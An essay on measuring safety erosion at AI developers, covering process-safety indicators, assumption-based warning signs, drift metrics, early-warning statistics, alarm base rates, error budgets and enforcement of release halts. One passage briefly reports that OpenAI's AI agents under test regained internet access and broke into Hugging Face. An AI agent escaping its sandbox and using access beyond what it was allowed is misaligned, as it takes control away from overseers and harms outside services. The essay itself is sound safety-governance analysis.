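Small differences in how an indicator is defined can determine whether it detects a problem. Suppose a team has closed nine easy findings in two days each and has had a difficult one open for 100 days. Its average time to close a finding is two days, because the average excludes open findings. The age of the oldest open findings would reveal the delay.

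Some of these indicators can be misleading. Waivers may increase only because staff have started to record exceptions they used to make informally. Testing may take fewer days because automated tests have become faster, so the days available for slow tests, such as trials with human participants, are a better measure. A recent change to a standard may have loosened it, as some revisions of safety frameworks did, so the content of the change needs to be checked as well as its date.

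One defence against gaming is to pair each indicator with a second that would get worse if someone manipulated the first. Engineers who close findings too early will have to reopen more of them. If testers stop reporting problems, the number of findings per day of testing falls. A company that starts the testing period before its model is finished will make more changes between the version it tests and the one it releases.

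Hardy (2026), in *Modeling the Adaptive Dynamics of Safety Management Systems*, proposes measuring the time between when a problem is detected and when management responds, which is a sensible quantity to track for internal warnings. Hardy then divides an organization's learning speed by this delay and calls the organization stable if the result is above 1. But the speed is a rate per unit of time and the delay is a length of time, so the result depends on the units. A value of 10 calculated in months becomes about 0.5 in weeks. Hardy also simulated the idea only qualitatively, after consulting three safety managers, so the delay is more useful than the threshold.

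### What process-safety indicators achieved

Oil and chemical companies have long used such measurements. According to Leveson, an inquiry into incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland suggested that companies may feel falsely safe because they focus on injuries to individual workers rather than on the safety of the process. After an explosion at another BP site, the Texas City refinery, killed 15 workers in 2005, the US Chemical Safety Board recommended common indicators for the industry. The American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, published a standard in 2010 and last revised it in August 2026.

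The American Petroleum Institute (API) standard for process safety indicators has four tiers. Tier 1 counts the more serious releases of hazardous material and Tier 2 the less serious ones. Tier 3 counts events that challenge safety systems, and Tier 4 measures how well staff carry out safety work. Keim, who testified to the Chemical Safety Board for the API, gave completed safety action items, on-schedule training and checks of safety-critical equipment as examples of Tier 4 indicators. *API Publishes Fourth Edition of Process Safety Performance Indicators Standard* (2026) explains that Tiers 1 and 2 are suitable for public reporting, while Tiers 3 and 4 are for internal use because they differ from plant to plant.

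The American Petroleum Institute's *API Process Safety Event (PSE) Public Reporting* shows that the five-year average rate of Tier 1 events at US refineries has fallen by 33% since 2012, and that of Tier 2 events by 34%. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the "five-year average" for 2012 covers only two years, one of which was 2011, by far the worst on record. Since 2015, the first year with a full five-year average, the rates have fallen by 26% and 28%. Most of this improvement came before 2020, and the averages have hardly changed since.

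The decline coincided with the standard, but there is no comparison group of refineries that didn't use it, so better equipment or regulation might explain the decline. The published figures are also lagging indicators, so they can't show whether the leading indicators in Tiers 3 and 4 prevented anything. The figures do show that competing companies can agree on definitions and publish comparable data for 15 years.

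The API warns against comparing one year with the next, because events are rare. Tier 1 events fell from 90 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, a drop that chance alone could easily produce. AI developers have far fewer known serious incidents, so they would have to rely mainly on equivalents of Tiers 3 and 4.

### Indicators from a safety case's assumptions

Leveson doubts that general indicators work well. She thinks decades of effort to find a few that apply across an industry have made little progress, and that such indicators may not exist. Her objection also applies to the table of AI indicators, so the table should serve only as a starting point. Collecting more data does not solve the problem. Just before the loss of Columbia, NASA's shuttle programme was gathering 600 measurements a month, none of which helped to predict the accident.

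Leveson's alternative starts from the assumptions that make people believe a particular system is safe. Analysts list the hazards, turn each into a constraint that must hold, and identify who or what enforces it. They then work out how that enforcement could fail and write down the assumptions behind expecting it to work. For each assumption, they ask whether it could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. Leveson prefers this question to an estimate of probability because people have often dismissed a hazard as too unlikely shortly before it caused an accident.

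Analysts next protect the vulnerable assumptions with measures that prevent failure or prepare for it. They also list foreseeable changes, such as new equipment, that should trigger a new analysis. Any assumption that remains uncertain becomes an indicator. Analysts write down the assumption in advance, along with how and when to check it and what to do if it no longer holds.

One of her examples comes from the safety authority that NASA set up after the Columbia accident. The authority had to approve exceptions to technical requirements, and its designers assumed that engineers would wait for approval. If reviews took too long, engineers might start to work around them, so a rise in review time would be a sign of trouble before anyone skipped a review.

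An AI developer could write similar entries for its own safety case. These are illustrations:

| Assumption | How and when to check it | Action if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents under test cannot reach the internet | A program tries to connect from every test environment, daily and after each repair | Stop the tests until a named manager outside the test team approves a restart |
| The new model has no dangerous ability that its fully assessed predecessor lacked | Run short tests in every risk area on the final version, and fully assess some models chosen at random | Complete a full assessment before release |
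| Engineers wait for safety reviews | Each month, measure review times and compare the list of launches with the list of completed reviews | Add reviewers or postpone launches |

Before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could have learned from the first check that they had regained internet access. But choosing the right assumption is much easier after a break-in. Such a list would fit naturally in the documentation that OpenAI wants developers to produce before continuing frontier training, since OpenAI's early guidelines cover operational practices as well as technical safeguards.

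The method depends on people acting on what they find. At Bhopal, an audit two years before the disaster reported most of the practices that later led to it, but the company did not make sure that anyone corrected them. When the plant switched off a refrigeration unit, most likely to save money, it also raised the alarm's temperature threshold, so the alarm could no longer give early warning. Someone who had written down "the tank stays cold" as an assumption would have had a reason to object to both changes.

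Dokas and colleagues used an extended version of the method at a drinking-water plant, which provides evidence that the method is practical. They identified 43 warning signs, only six of which staff already used. Managers and staff judged 14 important enough to adopt for the plant's safety system. Leveson's analysis of the new NASA authority produced 250 risks, most of which didn't need continual checks. Neither case shows that the indicators prevented an accident, and Leveson admits that her experience of documenting assumptions is not scientific proof.

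Frontier AI makes the method harder to apply, because a new model can break an assumption that nobody thought to write down. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) also find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers and researchers have so far made comparatively little use of established risk methods for frontier AI. General indicators are still useful, since a growing backlog can reveal trouble even when the analysts missed the relevant assumption.

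### Measuring drift in running software

Practice sometimes changes without anyone recording a decision. In *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, Krasnovsky (2026) proposes measuring this drift from counts that software already produces. The main example is the retry, in which a program repeats a failed request to another program. A retry can make the request succeed, but it also adds work, and programmers who allow one more retry may see only the benefit.

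Krasnovsky's observer, a monitoring program, counts first attempts and retries for two groups of requests and calculates each count's share of the total. Shares always add up to 100%, so when one count rises, the other shares fall even if their counts haven't changed. The observer avoids this problem by converting the shares into logarithms of their ratios, since the ratio between two counts doesn't depend on the others. It keeps a baseline, works out the latest direction of movement, and calculates how far the system could continue in that direction before reaching a limit.

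In two test runs, one group of requests had 100 first attempts and 20 retries in a ten-second window. Retries were therefore 16.7% of all attempts, well below a limit of 50%. In one run the share had just fallen to this level, and in the other it had just risen to it. A manager who looked only at the current share could not tell them apart. Krasnovsky then lowered the limits to 20% for the second run. The distance to the nearest limit, measured on the logarithmic scale, fell from 1.39 to 0.19, although the software was doing exactly the same thing. The calculation separates the two kinds of change:

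change in margin = change in limit − change in retry share.

Drift can change the accepted limits as well as actual practice, as it did with Alaska Airlines' greasing rule. A record of both would have shown that the rule had changed.

A test team could apply the same idea to its findings. Suppose company policy allows staff to waive one finding for every two they fix. Staff waive one for every eight at first and one for every four six months later, so the ratio has doubled and can double once more before it reaches the limit. If managers then change the policy to allow one waiver for every fix, the margin grows, but the team can see from its record that staff have not become stricter.

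Programmers also split, merge and replace software components. In eight test histories, an observer that kept the original list of components could assess only 129 of 362 cases, and misjudged whether the software was within its limits in 48 of those. An observer that tracked the changes assessed 304 cases, all correctly. A simpler version without logarithms did equally well, so the improvement came from keeping the list up to date. AI developers would similarly need to track changes when they reorganize teams or rename severity classes.

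The logarithms did help in a separate experiment, in which Krasnovsky gradually shifted computing power between components 250 times. The logarithmic version detected the shift about 50 seconds sooner on average. It raised nine false alarms, compared with six for the version without logarithms, but was still about 39 seconds faster with a stricter threshold that made the number of false alarms equal.

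Krasnovsky cautions that the distance to a limit does not predict when the software will reach it, because the direction may change. Krasnovsky also acknowledges that the faults in the test histories were scripted and that nobody has shown that crossing the chosen limits leads to a service failure. The method can't measure the pressure on the people who run the software. It is best suited to showing that practice has changed, and someone still has to find out why.

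### Slower recovery near a tipping point

A third approach is to look for statistical signs that a system is close to a tipping point, whatever its details. Ecologists developed it for lakes, fisheries and other systems that can collapse suddenly. Near some kinds of tipping point, a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. The disturbances last longer and add up, so the system swings more widely (its variance rises) and each measurement resembles the one before it more closely (its autocorrelation rises).

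The six-week test team from the earlier example behaves this way as new findings approach its maximum output of 11.25 a week. The figures below apply to small disturbances.

| New findings per week | Usual backlog | Weeks to clear half of a small surge | Correlation between one week's backlog and the next | Variance, compared with 10 findings a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50 | 6 | 0.89 | 0.8 |
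| 10 | 60 | 8 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 11 | 77 | 18 | 0.96 | 2.2 |
| 11.2 | 84 | 41 | 0.98 | 4.8 |

The slowdown is large, but hard to detect in practice. With a year of weekly figures, an estimate of the correlation is typically off by about 0.05, which is as much as the correlation differs between 10 and 11 findings a week. Frequent releases make the slowdown even harder to detect. If a company releases a model every 75 days, a new surge of findings starts after about 11 weeks, before a team with 11 findings a week has cleared half of the last one.

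In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) measured how often such signs fail. They used three datasets: a simulated population with 40 observations, a laboratory population of water fleas with 16, and a climate record from Antarctic ice with 121. They fitted two models to each dataset, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching collapse, and generated 500 artificial records from each model. When they set the threshold to give 5% false alarms, rising variance detected 25% of the collapses in the records based on the simulated population and about 5% in those based on the other two datasets, which is no better than chance.

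Fitting the two models and comparing how well each explained the data worked better, detecting 61%, 34% and 100% of collapses. The test favoured this method because the same models had generated the artificial records. Still, it suggests that a developer with good records should fit an overload model to them instead of looking for a general rise in variance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each made about a dozen major releases, which gives fewer observations than the water flea data.

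The method has other weaknesses when applied to AI releases. Autocorrelation requires evenly spaced measurements, and filling the gaps between irregular releases with estimates creates artificial autocorrelation. A sudden change, such as a shorter deadline, may also give no warning, because it moves the tipping point at once. The method also suits only some of the models, since in the confidence-trap simulation, for example, disaster can occur without recovery slowing down.

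An early-warning indicator can fail even when the theory behind it fits the system. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) studied honey bee colonies using three mathematical models, all of which had a transition at which recovery should slow down. In simulations, a year of data gave no lasting significant warning, and the signal took about 1,600 days to become clear.

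Proverbio and colleagues then examined temperature records from ten real hives, five of which had a mite infestation and eventually collapsed. A score of 0.5 means an indicator separates collapsing hives from surviving ones no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. Variance scored 0.32 with daily data and 0.53 with data every 20 minutes, while autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38, respectively. Average temperature did best, with 0.57 and 0.66. Ten hives are too few to be conclusive, but a manager would probably also do better to watch the backlog itself before calculating its autocorrelation.

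Tests of warning signs are often biased because they start with systems that are known to have collapsed. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance, without having moved closer to a tipping point, and found that common warning signs still appeared unusually often. A study of indicators at AI companies would therefore have to include quiet periods as well as the months before an incident.

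### How often an alarm would be right

Even a good indicator gives many false alarms if serious erosion is rare. Suppose that safety erodes seriously in 5% of quarters, and that an indicator detects 80% of these cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the other quarters. In 1,000 quarters:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious erosion | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No serious erosion | 95 | 855 | 950 |
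| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are correct, or about 30%. An alarm still raises the probability of serious erosion from 5% to about 30%, while the absence of one lowers it to about 1%. An indicator that detected 5% of cases with a 5% false-alarm rate, like rising variance in the water-flea example, would leave the probability at 5%.

A manager could wait to act until two indicators raise an alarm. If both have the error rates above and their errors are independent, a double alarm is right 77% of the time, but requiring both alarms misses 36% of cases, compared with 20% for a single indicator. Independence is doubtful when both indicators use the same database of findings, since testers who stop reporting would distort both.

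Whether 30% is good enough depends on the response an alarm triggers. *Early warning signals* (2013), a review of the ecological research, argues that many false alarms can be acceptable when missing a collapse would do more harm. In this example, the company responds 135 times to find 40 real cases. Responding is worthwhile if the benefit of finding a case is more than about 3.4 times the burden of one response. A two-week review by outsiders could easily meet that condition, while a six-month halt to all releases might not.

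The indicators' error rates would be hard to establish. If 5% of quarters were bad, a single company would have one bad quarter every five years on average. Ten companies would need ten years to produce about 20 bad quarters, and if the indicator detected 16 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Developers would have to start using indicators without knowing their error rates, and choose responses that would do little harm if the indicator were wrong.

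### Error budgets

Software companies can decide whether to release new features by measuring failures against an error budget, the amount of failure a service may have in a given period. Google's engineers popularized this practice. If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, a service with a million requests a month has a budget of 1,000 failures. A faulty update that causes 600 failures leaves 400 for the rest of the month. Once the budget is gone, the team releases only urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again.

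This is a balancing loop, because releases cause failures, which then stop further releases. It also gives programmers who want to release quickly a reason to care about reliability, since careless work uses up their budget. Managers set the rule before anyone is under pressure to break it.

Error budgets don't transfer directly to AI models, because a company can tolerate 1,000 failed requests but not a catastrophe. It could instead limit the conditions that make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose each serious finding has a deadline, and each week a finding is overdue uses one unit of a quarterly budget of 30. Ten findings that are each three weeks overdue would use the whole budget, and the company would release no new models until it had cleared them.

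A finding counts against this budget only after its deadline passes. Counting every finding immediately would penalize thorough testing and give testers more reason to keep quiet. Engineers could still give findings generous deadlines or low severity ratings, so someone outside the product team should set both. Any single finding that is dangerous enough should stop a release immediately, however much of the budget remains.

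For less certain indicators, such as a rise in waivers, an alarm could trigger a short review, and releases would stop only if the review confirmed the problem. With the error rates in the example, a company that stopped releases at every alarm would do so about once every two years, and 70% of those stops would be unnecessary.

### Who could enforce a halt

Managers can enforce an error budget on a website because the company loses customers when the site fails. The incentive is weaker at an AI developer, where outsiders may bear most of the harm and a halt helps competitors. Some fast-moving signals already lead to action. For example, OpenAI's staff should pause an activity after a severe alert. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of a concern. A limit on waivers or overdue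 findings would be a harder test, because it would restrict the managers themselves. Authority over the limit would be safer with a board committee or an oversight trust than with the people responsible for the launch.

Governments could enforce a limit that a developer had adopted. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers the company's models under both California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's AI Act. If a developer wrote a limit on overdue findings into such a document, exceeding it could have legal consequences. But California's maximum fine is much less than a delayed release could cost. The US federal government's review of models is voluntary and, as Axios reported in August, its details are not public, so it gives the government no clear power to stop a release.

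An agreement between developers would reduce the competitive disadvantage of stopping. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal that would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate each time their systems reach an agreed threshold. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal leaves open what the threshold would be and how a developer would pass. It also covers models rather than the organizations that build them, so a developer could pass even as its backlog grew and its reviewers had less time.

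Whoever enforces a limit would need to inspect the original findings, waivers and warnings, because a developer that submitted only totals could stay within the limit by reclassifying individual items.
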